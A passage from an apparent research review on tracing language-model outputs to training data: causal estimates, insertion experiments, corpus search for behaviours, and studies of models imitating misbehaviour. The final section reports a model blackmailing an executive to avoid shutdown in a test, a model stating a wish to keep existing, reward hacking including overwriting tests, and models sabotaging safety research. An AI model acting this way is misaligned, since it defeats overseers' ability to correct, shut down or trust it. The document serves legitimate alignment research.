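If we ignore fame, accuracy is 78% for sentences in the corpus and 42% for the others, a difference of about 37 points. But most of the sentences in the corpus are about famous people, whom the model knows well anyway. Within each group, the difference is only 2 points. The general formula is

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

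Here X is whether the sentence is in the corpus, Y is whether the model gets it right, and Z is fame. The expression do(X) means we set X ourselves instead of just observing it.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, applied this approach to 32 models that fill in missing words. Most of them were versions of BERT. The team drew a graph of which variables they thought affected which others, used it to decide what to adjust for, and estimated three effects:

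- **Exact sentence.** Does the model do better if the completed sentence occurs in its training data? For example, the data contains "The Big Bang Theory was originally aired on CBS" but not "CBS debuted The Big Bang Theory".
- **Usual answer for the wording.** Does the model choose the answer that most often appears with a phrase such as "debuted on", whatever the programme?
- **Usual partner of the subject.** Does the model choose the name that most often appears with the subject, whatever the question? For instance, it might complete "Safari was sold to" with "Apple".

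The table shows the estimates in percentage points:

| Model | Exact sentence | Usual answer for the wording | Usual partner of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
| Average of 25 retrained BERT models | 3.73 | 9.12 | 17.83 |
| RoBERTa-base | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |

The exact sentence had a small effect on average. For most models, how often two names appeared together mattered much more. But the effect of the exact sentence varied widely. In the retrained BERT models, it was 42 points for questions about religion and zero for questions about a programme's original language.

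These estimates depend on the graph being correct, and Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that an omitted variable could bias the results. How natural a sentence sounds could be one source of bias, because a natural wording is more likely to appear in the corpus and is probably also easier for a model to complete. The formula adjusts for wording, but the comparisons pair a sentence that is in the corpus with a different wording that isn't, so the adjustment may be incomplete.

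Lesci and colleagues instead used the order of training. A model gets better at predicting most text as it trains, including text it hasn't seen, so improvement alone doesn't show that it learned from a particular text. The team subtracted the improvement on held-out text, a method called *difference-in-differences*:

effect = (change on trained text) − (change on held-out text)

Suppose the average log-probability of some training sequences rises from −5,000 just before the model trains on them to −4,970 at a later checkpoint. If the average for held-out sequences rises from −5,010 to −4,990 over the same period, the estimated effect of training on the first group is 30 − 20 = 10. This assumes that both groups would have improved by the same amount if the model had not trained on the first.

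The team applied the method to Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured the log-probability of 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 points in the first pass through the data. Training on a sequence always had some immediate effect, but by the end of the pass it was often too small to detect. The sequences used last had the strongest remaining effects. Effects were stronger and lasted longer in larger models, and the smallest model showed no lasting effect.

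This supports the concern that a document's effect may not survive until the end of training. However, the method estimates averages for large groups of sequences that the model was trained on at about the same time, not effects for single documents. It also measures how much training on a text helps the model predict that same text, but a page could help a model answer questions about Curie without the model memorizing its wording.

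### Training hundreds of models on random subsets

Removing a document and retraining is the most direct test, but comparing two models isn't enough, because randomness in training, such as the order of the data, usually changes a model more than one document does. To deal with this, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, trained 400 models for each of three collections, C4, Wikipedia and the news collection RealNews. They took about 2.1 million documents from each collection and trained each model, which had about 112 million parameters, on a random quarter of those documents.

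Any given document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300. Its *counterfactual memorisation* is

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without it

To measure the influence of x on another text, we replace accuracy on x with accuracy on that text. The same 400 models provide estimates for every document, so there is no need to retrain for each one. Rankings from separate sets of models already agreed closely when each set had 96 models.

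A news report about a Texas student's suspension scored 0.28, meaning that models trained on it predicted 28 percentage points more of its tokens correctly than models that weren't. An article about new stock options scored only 0.036. The same website published nearly identical articles about other companies, so models could learn the template from those. Among documents with near-duplicates, the score fell as the number of near-duplicates rose (correlation −0.39). Tests that count how often a model reproduces a text show the opposite relationship, because repeated text is easier to reproduce even though each copy is less necessary.

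Training each model on a random quarter of the corpus also changes what the score means. In the example with 200 documents about Curie, each model would see about 50 of them. Any one document would have an expected effect of about 0.6 points, almost 100 times the effect of removing it from the full corpus. The score can therefore detect some influence that redundancy would hide in the full corpus, but it may exaggerate the effect of removing one document from that corpus.

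For most held-out news articles, no single training document had much influence. The strongest influences came from documents with almost the same text. A Reuters story about archaeologists in Israel, for example, raised accuracy on an identical copy by 38 points. A longer report on a turkey recall raised accuracy on another website's report of the same recall by only 3.6 points.

A text search could have found most of these strong individual influences. But the models were small and were trained on their data 60 times over, which encourages memorisation. Zhang and colleagues suspect that larger models would show more influence between documents that share meaning but not wording. Training 400 copies of a large model to check this would take far too much compute.

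### Inserting text at random

Researchers can also add their own documents instead of removing existing ones, and train a single model. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) created pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters. One model in each pair trained on ordinary web text, and the other on nearly the same text with book passages, biographies, test questions and other material inserted. The training sets had 100 or 500 billion tokens. The team randomly assigned each text to be inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

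Choosing at random which texts to insert removes the common cause, because the texts inserted 256 times were, on average, no more famous and no easier to predict than those left out. If the model predicts the inserted texts better, the insertions must be the reason. Wei and colleagues contrast this with studies of ordinary training data, where it is hard to tell whether a model remembers a sentence because it was repeated or because it is simple.

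The table shows how well the model's loss distinguished inserted texts from texts left out, for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens (as before, 0.5 means guessing):

| Copies inserted | Passages from little-known books | Invented biographies | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

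One copy was therefore almost undetectable for an individual text, but an average over many texts can reveal smaller effects. With 100 billion training tokens, a single copy of each question raised average accuracy on three benchmarks. So we can know that single copies have an effect without knowing whether one of them caused a particular answer.

The same number of copies also had less effect in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. Timing had a large effect in the smaller models. When the team inserted texts only during the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorized them. Inserting them only during the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading the copies throughout training.

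*Hubble* also tested whether models could use what they had learned in a different form. Training on paraphrased biographies let a model answer questions about the people in them. With many repetitions, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases recalled details from a name alone better than the one trained on exact copies. But training on paraphrased MMLU questions didn't help with the originals, and training on WinoGrande questions in one format sometimes lowered accuracy on the same questions in another. So a text may not explain an answer in a different format, even if it is in the training data and the model has memorised it.

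Later projects have reduced the compute needed for insertion experiments or made them more precise. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran many insertion experiments in one training run and released OLMo-2-style models with 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a near-twin of the official OLMo 2 1B model, made by repeating its 50-billion-token intermediate stage with the same data in the same order, except for the inserted documents. One document from each matched pair, chosen by coin flip, is inserted, so the other serves as a control.

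*Learned, Then Lost* (2026) used matched runs to follow the effect of inserting a passage as one of the 256 sequences in a training batch. The effect on the loss was about 0.04 *nats* (a unit of log-probability) at step 249, but undetectable by the end of training. The paper calculates that the experiment would have detected a fabricated passage's effect if that effect had stayed the same size. This is a direct example of a model learning from a text that no longer affects it when training ends.

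*LECAT* (2026) trains a 68-million-parameter model from scratch on synthetic stories about made-up groups, including "valins", who are poor. It does this because the mixture of documents used to train ordinary open models could confound the results.

Insertion experiments measure the effect of adding text, as the tail-patch test does, but they add it during training, so later training can reinforce or erase the effect. They show what a given amount of a certain kind of text *can* do, not what an existing page did. For example, if 16 copies of an invented biography can teach a model where someone was born, that doesn't show that the model needed any particular page about Curie.

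### How search helps with causal tests

We have to find the documents that might have caused an output before we can remove them. No single search method is likely to find all 200 documents about Curie, so it makes sense to combine several, including gradient-based ones. If retraining without the documents they find has little effect, documents that every search missed may still be causing the output, so it helps to estimate how many remain.

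Counts help us choose which test to run. If a distinctive passage occurs in only one document, removing that document is a sensible experiment. If a claim occurs in 10,000 documents, removing one would almost certainly show nothing, so only testing them as a group is worth the compute. Counts also let us compare an ordinary text with the inserted ones. Sixteen copies in 100 billion tokens is the same rate as about 740 copies in OLMo 2's 4.6 trillion. This comparison is rough, because timing, model size and near-duplicates also matter.

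Insertion experiments need search to make sure the inserted text isn't already in the corpus. Wei and colleagues removed 7,540 training documents that matched their inserted texts. Without this step, some texts in the group with zero copies would have had copies in the corpus, and the measured effects would have been too small.

Search can sometimes rule out a document as a cause without any retraining. If a page isn't in the training data, training on it can't have caused the output, although the model may have trained on a copy. If the page is there, we can sometimes check whether the model already knew the answer before training on it. Pythia's training data and saved checkpoints are public, so we can find when the model reached a page and test a checkpoint from just before. If that checkpoint already answers "Warsaw" with the same probability as the final model, the model must have learned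 the answer from earlier text, though the page may still have helped the model retain it.

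## How can a corpus be searched for a behaviour rather than a phrase?

To test whether a model learned a behaviour from its training text, we first have to find text that shows the behaviour. A phrase search misses some examples and returns false matches. A writer can admit an error with "Wait, that's wrong", "Scratch that" or "I misread the question", and the words "wait" and "wrong" also appear on many pages where nobody admits an error. A search for a behaviour therefore starts with a written definition. Queries and a classifier then pick out candidates, and people label a sample of them to estimate how common the behaviour is.

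### Writing a definition

To search a corpus for a behaviour such as resistance to shutdown, we have to define which kinds of text count. A story may show a robot refusing to switch off, a news report may describe such a robot, and an essay may warn against building one.

Similar behaviours also need definitions that tell them apart. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) separates *verification*, which means pausing to check a step without abandoning it, from *backtracking*, which means recognising an error or dead end and going back. "Let me check that 7 × 8 is 56" is verification, while "This can't reach 32, so I'll start again" is backtracking.

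Examples of a behaviour can conflict with its definition. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) defines backtracking as revising or dropping a hypothesis and then changing direction, and lists "Wait, that's wrong" as an example. If a writer says this but then decides that the step was right, the text fits the example but not the definition.

The definition must also specify the unit of counting. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) counts each behaviour at most once per response, so a solution that backtracks ten times scores 1 for backtracking, whereas it would score 10 if every occurrence were counted.

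To test a definition, two people label the same texts without seeing each other's answers. Simple agreement is misleading for rare behaviours. If each reader marks a random 1% of documents, they will agree on 98% of them by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The random readers would score 0, and perfect agreement scores 1.

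### Queries and classifiers

A keyword list is the easiest query to write. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) detects backtracking with words such as "hold on", "actually" and "mistake". *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) uses a longer list, fixed before the experiments so that the results couldn't influence the choice of words. The researchers had not yet checked the list against hand labels, so they used it only to compare conditions, not to count real revisions.

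The most complete example of such a search is *Counting the Uncounted*, in which Rafe and Das (2026) looked for crashes involving a pregnant person in 5,018,079 Texas police reports. Specific terms such as "unborn" and "trimester" matched 5,416 reports, and a language model confirmed 97.9% of them. Everyday terms such as "expecting" and "with child" added 1,424 reports, but the model confirmed only 2.1% of these. Many of the rejected reports described drivers "expecting" traffic to stop.

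The everyday terms were still worth including because they found about 30 more cases, and the model could reject the false matches. In a web corpus, a word like "actually" would match far too many pages for the model to check, so the search would need a second condition, such as "I was wrong" appearing nearby.

Embedding search, starting from a few known examples, can find wording that the list lacks, and a classifier can go further. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how developers of a Japanese language model had a large model rate the educational value of web documents, trained a small embedding-based classifier on the ratings, and ran it on all 24.5 billion documents in the FineWeb corpus. The same approach could be used to look for backtracking, but a behaviour is usually much rarer than educational text.

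It also helps to look beyond the keyword matches. To study how the Pile and Dolma 3 link categories with features, *LECAT* had a language model label 2,000 excerpts that mentioned both the category and the feature, and 2,000 that mentioned only the category but could express the same association in other words. People agreed with the model's labels 83% of the time.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose 10,000 of a billion documents show a behaviour, and a classifier flags 90% of these (its *sensitivity*) and 0.1% of all other documents (its *false-positive rate*). It returns 9,000 true hits and about 1,000,000 false ones, so fewer than one hit in a hundred is correct. The number of hits overstates the behaviour's frequency about a hundredfold.

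Raising the sensitivity to 100% would add only 1,000 true hits, whereas halving the false-positive rate would remove 500,000 false ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about moderation at Pinterest. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the hits false. The behaviour in our example is a hundred times rarer than such content.

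A second stage can remove most of the false hits. A larger language model only has to read the million flagged documents, a thousandth of the corpus. Suppose it accepts 95% of the true hits and 0.5% of the false ones:

| Stage | True cases | False hits | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 9,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.9% |
| Larger model | 8,550 | 5,000 | 63% |

People can then label a random 1,000 of the 13,550 documents that remain. If 631 are true cases, an estimated 8,550 of the 13,550 are too, give or take about 400 (a 95% interval). The two stages keep 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the true cases, so the estimate for the whole corpus is 8,550 / 0.855 = 10,000 true cases.

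The second model's false-positive rate could be higher in practice, because the documents that the first classifier wrongly flags are the ones that most resemble real cases. Labelling the 1,000 documents by hand would reveal this, since fewer of them than expected would be real cases.

### Correcting the estimate

We could also try to correct the first classifier's count directly. Let θ be the true share of documents with the behaviour, r the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. The share of documents flagged is

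p = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for language models used as judges:

θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

With the exact rates, this gives 10,000 documents. But p and f are almost equal here, so a tiny error in f changes the estimate greatly. If we measured f as 0.099% instead of 0.1%, we would get about 21,000 documents, and at 0.101% we would get about −1,100. To measure f with a standard error of 1% of its value, we would need to label about 10 million ordinary documents. The correction also becomes unstable when r and f are close together, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes, because the classifier then barely separates the two groups.

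Applying the correction only to the hits solves this problem, because real cases are more common among them. In our example, a 1% error in the second model's false-positive rate then changes the estimated number of true hits by only about 50. Rafe and Das applied the correction only to their 6,840 keyword matches, about 78% of which were real cases. Two readers independently labelled 229 reports without seeing the model's scores, and reached a kappa of 0.94 on the 212 that both felt able to judge.

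We must then estimate the number of missed cases separately. Rafe and Das had the model read 499,306 random reports that the keywords hadn't matched. It flagged 45. People could settle 42 of these and confirmed 14. This implies about 148 missed cases in the whole collection, so the keywords had found 97.3% of all cases. The final estimate was 5,467 crashes, with a 95% interval from 5,306 to 5,577.

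Random sampling wouldn't work as well in the billion-document example, where the classifier misses only one case per million unflagged documents. Dobi and colleagues instead sample documents with high classifier scores more often, then weight each one by the inverse of its chance of selection. A document with a one-in-ten chance counts as 10 documents, and one with a one-in-10,000 chance counts as 10,000. Every document needs some chance of selection, or the estimate could miss a whole kind of case. However, a single unexpected case with a large weight can make the estimate very uncertain.

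### Verification and backtracking in mathematical text

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) searched pretraining text for reasoning behaviours after noticing a difference between two models. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards successful attempts, on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%. Before this training, Qwen checked its work and backtracked much more often than Llama.

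Gandhi and colleagues then sampled 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web text. They used a larger Qwen model to count each occurrence of verification, backtracking, *subgoal setting* (splitting a problem into steps) and *backward chaining* (working back from the goal). They report that behaviours such as verification and backtracking were infrequent even in this text.

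The paper doesn't report checking the classifier against human labels. If backtracking is rare, false positives could make up much of its count, so the true rate might be even lower. The search also doesn't show why Qwen and Llama differed, because it didn't compare the two models' own training data.

The next experiment tested whether such text could change a model. The team sorted OpenWebMath documents into a set that showed the behaviours and a control set that mostly didn't. The larger Qwen model rewrote both as questions, thoughts and answers, producing 8.3 million tokens per set. After further pretraining on the first set, Llama improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning, but it improved only a little when the control set was used instead.

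This is good evidence that a small amount of text can prepare a model to learn these behaviours. It is weaker evidence about the original web pages, because the instructions for rewriting the first set explicitly called for the behaviours and those for the control set didn't. Llama may have learned mainly from what the larger model added.

In another test, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Wrong solutions that showed the behaviours helped as much as correct ones, but placeholder text of the same length didn't help. A search for the source of backtracking should therefore include failed attempts, which a filter for high-quality mathematics might remove.

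### Reflection before post-training

Essential AI's *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) measured a related behaviour in 40 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2. The researchers gave each checkpoint faulty reasoning followed by "Wait," and tested whether it could still solve the problem. Across six tasks, the model succeeded at least once in 231 of the 240 combinations of task and checkpoint, and in 154 when the faulty reasoning was its own.

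Requiring only one success is a lenient standard, and the researchers counted every correct answer as reflection, even if the model didn't mention the error. They also measured *explicit* reflection, such as "Wait, we forgot the cow!", using a language model as the classifier. According to human labels, 95% to 100% of the cases the classifier flagged were real, but it found only 61% to 76% of the real cases. Explicit reflection became more common as pretraining continued.

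These counts cover model outputs, not training documents. The researchers were surprised by how much explicit reflection they saw in models trained on ordinary web text, and left the search for its source to future work. OLMo 2's training data is public, so others could search it.

Pretrained models rarely reflect without being prompted to. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found spontaneous self-reflection in about 0.6% of cases on a set of mathematics problems, far less often than after post-training.

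### Post-training data and AI-written web pages

A search that covers only pretraining data can miss the text that made a behaviour common. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, a base model's backtracking score on coding problems was 0.00. It rose to 5.10 in correct answers after ten steps of fine-tuning on reasoning examples, but stayed at 0.00 in incorrect ones.

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) analyses only pretraining, partly on the grounds that post-training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. That is reasonable for studying what a model *can* do, but to explain why a model often admits errors, we need to account for a change from 0.6% to a much higher rate.

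Searching only post-training data could be just as misleading. *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning alone never led a model to use a special reflection token, but adding examples during pretraining did.

Recent web text also needs its own search because it may contain conversations with earlier AI systems. If a page reproduces a chatbot's apology for a mistake, a new model trained on that page can learn how AI assistants respond to correction. Older corpora such as the Pile, from 2020, contain no ChatGPT conversations, so searching them can't show how common such examples are now.

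Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated how much AI-written text Common Crawl contains. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. In the last crawl, about 24% of pages with enough text to analyse contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The share was 33% for English-only pages and about 6% for pages on .edu and .gov sites.

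The team corrected these figures for the AI detectors' errors. They used crawls from before 2022 to help measure the false-positive rate, because those crawls should contain almost no AI-written text. The same method would work in a search for chatbot conversations, since nearly every hit in a 2019 crawl would be a false positive.

The 24% figure includes product descriptions, articles and human writing edited with AI, so it doesn't measure how many pages contain AI dialogue. Filtering before training could also raise or lower the share in a particular model's data.

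### What a null result means

Finding no examples in a sample doesn't show that the corpus has none. If a perfect classifier finds none in n random documents, the 95% upper limit on the true share is about 3/n. For a sample of 200,000 documents, the limit is 1.5 per 100,000, or 15,000 documents in a corpus of a billion. Our example corpus has 10,000 true cases, and a sample of this size would miss all of them about 14% of the time.

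An imperfect classifier weakens the result further, and with a sensitivity of 70% the limit rises to about 21,000 documents. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language model that judged the work of AI agents and caught only about a fifth of the types of defect. In one dataset the model flagged nothing, so the Rogan–Gladen formula had no hits to correct and couldn't recover the true rate. As with a phrase search, we should therefore first test the search on text known to contain the behaviour, including examples in unusual wording.

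If a sensitive search of all the training text found no examples of the behaviour, that would be much stronger evidence that the model didn't imitate direct examples. It still wouldn't rule out a source in training. The model might have combined habits that it learned separately, or followed a description of the behaviour. It could also have produced the behaviour by chance during reinforcement learning and received a reward for it. A search of the original datasets wouldn't find that attempt, because the model generated the text during training.

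## Do AI systems imitate misbehaviour described in their training text?

In 2025, Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 control of a fictional company's email system. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to take the model offline. The model used blackmail in up to 96% of runs. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats* quotes the company's explanation from May 2026 that "the original source of the behavior was internet text that portrays AI as evil". If so, searching the training text might reveal where the behaviour came from.

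### The hypothesis and its rivals

The *imitation hypothesis* is that a model misbehaves in a certain way because its training text depicts AI systems misbehaving that way. This is a claim about influence, so it implies that the model would misbehave less often if it had been trained without those depictions. The idea is often called *self-fulfilling misalignment*, after Alex Turner's post *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025). A *misaligned* system acts against the intentions of the people who develop or use it.

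A model could imitate misbehaviour in its training text in two ways. It might continue a prompt as a familiar kind of story. If the internet is full of stories about evil superintelligences, a model might treat evil as the natural way to continue a prompt that casts it as one. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* describes this mechanism but argues against it. A model might also learn from general claims, such as an essay predicting that powerful AI systems will deceive their developers, even if the essay gives no example of a system doing so.

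There are three main rival explanations:

- **Reinforcement learning.** Training rewarded the behaviour, or something similar to it.
- **Reasoning from the prompt.** The prompt gave the model a goal and an obstacle, and the model worked out that blackmail would remove the obstacle.
- **Human conduct.** The training text is full of people who use secrets as leverage and fight to keep their jobs, and the model behaved as a person in its position might.

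These can also work together. For example, a model might learn from stories that AI systems resist shutdown, then work out from the prompt how to resist it.

### What a search would find under each explanation

| Explanation | What the training text should contain | What should reduce the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | AI systems doing the same thing, or claims that they do | Removing that text and retraining |
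| Reinforcement learning | Possibly nothing relevant, because the model generated the rewarded attempts itself | Changing the rewards |
| Reasoning from the prompt | General text about goals, plans and obstacles | Removing the goal or the threat from the prompt |
| Human conduct | People blackmailing others or resisting dismissal | Removing text about people who do this |

Unfortunately, a large web corpus will contain nearly everything in the middle column, whichever explanation is true. Bayes' rule shows why finding it tells us so little. For imitation and any one rival,

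odds after the search = odds before × P(result | imitation) / P(result | rival)

Suppose a model resists shutdown, and we search a trillion tokens of web text for stories about computers that do the same. The probability of finding some is perhaps 0.99 if imitation caused the model's behaviour and 0.98 if it didn't. The ratio is 1.01, so finding them barely changes the odds that imitation was the cause. Finding none would halve those odds, but this is very unlikely because the behaviour is so common in fiction.

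A search is more informative when the model's output shares an unusual detail with a training document, as OLMo 2's wrong cutoff date did. Blackmail over an affair is too common a plot to link an output to a particular document.

The date of the text also matters. Since 2025, the web has contained news reports about Claude blackmailing an executive, so a search of a recent corpus could easily return them. These reports can't explain the original result, because the models in that test finished pretraining before the reports appeared. But they could give a newer model both an example to imitate and a clue that the situation is a test.

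### Searching open corpora for depictions

It is hard to find published counts of text that depicts AI systems resisting shutdown, deceiving or blackmailing people, or noticing a test, even for corpora that anyone can search. The closest figure comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which used a blocklist to remove text from DCLM, an open web corpus. The blocklist targeted general discussion of AI and negative mentions of intelligent non-human entities, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, or about 46.5 billion of 500 billion tokens.

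This isn't an estimate of how often web text depicts AI misbehaviour, because the first category includes neutral and favourable discussion, and a blocklist probably catches many pages that mention AI only in passing. Counting depictions of one behaviour would require a full search of the kind described earlier.

### The shutdown query

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues made an early attempt to trace this kind of behaviour using influence functions, which rely on gradients rather than text search. They examined a conversation in which a user tells an AI assistant that it is no longer useful and will be shut down, and the assistant replies that it would like to continue existing.

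For the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential training passages mostly shared phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise largely unrelated to it. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they were closer to the reply in theme and included science fiction about AI systems with human-like feelings and a wish to survive.

Grosse and colleagues took this as support for imitation and as weak evidence against the idea that the model was planning to protect itself. They also noted that a general ability to plan might come from so many passages that none would rank highly. A ranked list favours causes concentrated in a few documents, which limits its use for comparing the rival explanations. The scores were also estimates, and nobody retrained the model without the science fiction to check them. Finally, the assistant only expressed a wish, whereas Claude Opus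 4 took an action in a simulated company.

### Removing and adding text about AI

Tice and colleagues tested the hypothesis by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality documents. There were four versions:

- **Unfiltered**, with the natural amount of text about AI.
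- **Filtered**, without the text that the blocklist flagged. Other documents from the corpus, repeated, took its place.
- **Misalignment added**, with unfiltered data plus about 1% synthetic documents (text written by language models) in which AI systems choose a misaligned action.
- **Alignment added**, with unfiltered data plus about 1% synthetic documents in which they choose an aligned one.

To measure behaviour, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on articles, podcasts and textbook chapters about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which is misaligned but has some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. In one question, an AI system is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the system's own.

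The synthetic documents covered the same situations as 2,671 of these questions, those based on articles. There were about 2,800 documents of each kind per question, in forms such as news reports, research papers and science fiction. The other 1,503 questions, based on textbooks, had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training:

| Model | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
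|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment added | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about misaligned AI raised the rate by six percentage points on questions about the situations they described, but did not raise it on other questions. The documents about aligned AI had a much larger effect, which carried over to new situations.

Each question has two options, and the team presented them in both orders, so a model with no preference would choose the misaligned action half of the time. The unfiltered model was already close to that, at 45%. Billions of tokens about misaligned AI brought it to roughly no overall preference, but didn't make it favour misaligned actions. The six-point rise could partly reflect differences between training runs, because the team trained each version only once, and its error bars cover changes in prompt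 wording, not repeated training.

The filtered model provides better evidence for the imitation hypothesis because the filter removed text that people actually wrote. The model chose the misaligned action 14 points less often on one set of questions and 18 points less often on the other. But the filter removed favourable and neutral text about AI along with the depictions of misbehaviour, so the comparison can't show which kind mattered. Tice and colleagues also suggest that this model had probably learned little about why an AI system might deceive anyone. It may have chosen the more pleasant-sounding action because it hadn't learned the advantage of the other one.

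Many of the documents about aligned AI describe a system that considers a misaligned action and then rejects it. A search for AI systems contemplating deception would return these documents, even though adding them to the training text made the model choose misaligned actions less often. The number of hits for a behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how the text affects the model, unless the search also records whether the system in each document rejects the action.

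### What happened after post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training, which used 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 comparisons between answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the questions with matching documents. The model with added documents about aligned AI did so 9% of the time.

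The effect of the documents about *misaligned* AI reversed after post-training. The model trained with these documents added throughout pretraining then chose misaligned actions less often than the unfiltered model, with or without the instruction. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with more exposure to a bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, which would make the behaviour easier to suppress in post-training.

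Tice and colleagues also tried adding the synthetic documents only near the end, either in the last 9% of training or in an extra stage that made up the final 1%. Before post-training, late insertion shifted the models' choices more than insertion throughout, both toward and away from misalignment. Adding documents about misaligned AI late could also produce an increase in misaligned choices that lasted through post-training. For documents about aligned AI, the rates of misaligned choices after post-training were similar, at 13.2% with insertion throughout and 15.2% with insertion in the final 1%.

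The models were too small to run an email account or carry out a plan, so the study measures only which of two actions a model selects. The post-training also did not include reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, now a large part of training for the most capable models. Adding documents about aligned AI did not prevent a related problem, in which a model becomes broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

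### Documents about reward hacking

An earlier experiment by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reported in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), tested whether a model can pick up a behaviour from text that only discusses it. The behaviour was *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as rewriting the tests that grade a program. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents, neither of which demonstrates reward hacking. One set describes a fictional world in which Claude often hacks rewards, and the other describes a world in which it never does.

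The team continued training several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that invited exaggeration or other shortcuts. The table shows how often two of the most capable models hacked the reward:

| Model | Before | After "Claude hacks" documents | After "Claude never hacks" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The first set of documents also increased the share of responses in which the XL model reasoned explicitly about maximising its reward, from 0.5% to 7.3%. But the same documents didn't increase reward hacking in a model called L, and Hu and colleagues don't know why.

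Both sets of documents used words related to reward hacking about equally often, but they had opposite effects. This is good evidence that the models learned from what the documents claimed. It also shows a limitation of text search, because the two sets would have looked nearly identical in a keyword count.

More serious behaviour was still rare. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct formatting, the Haiku model trained on the "Claude hacks" documents tried to overwrite the tests on 0.09% of programming tasks, compared with 0.02% for the ordinary version. More realistic post-training reduced the rate to about zero, but smaller effects on ordinary reward hacking and on flattery of the user's political views sometimes remained.

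Hu and colleagues call their work preliminary, and their documents were far more concentrated than anything on the web. The models trained three times on the set in which Claude hacks, which had 149.9 million tokens and referred to Claude by name. Stories about HAL 9000 are not about Claude, so a model would have to see itself as the same kind of thing as HAL before imitating it.

### Evidence for reinforcement learning

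A model's behaviour can change without any change in its training text. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, a 2026 forum post, compares two open models, OLMo-3-32B-Think and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think. They share pretraining and post-training data, but the second had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Statements that it was being tested appeared about twice as often in its outputs as in the first model's.

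The extra reinforcement learning must have caused the increase, apart from any random variation in the measurements, but it didn't necessarily create the behaviour. A model can only say it suspects a test if it has some idea of what a test is, which it could have learned from articles about AI evaluation or from the post-training examples. Both sources are open, so anyone could search them for statements about suspecting a test.

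During reinforcement learning, models can also draw on associations from text they were trained on earlier. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues, describes models that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved in other ways, including sabotaging safety research. When the training instructions presented the cheating as acceptable, this wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, although the models still cheated more than 99% of the time.

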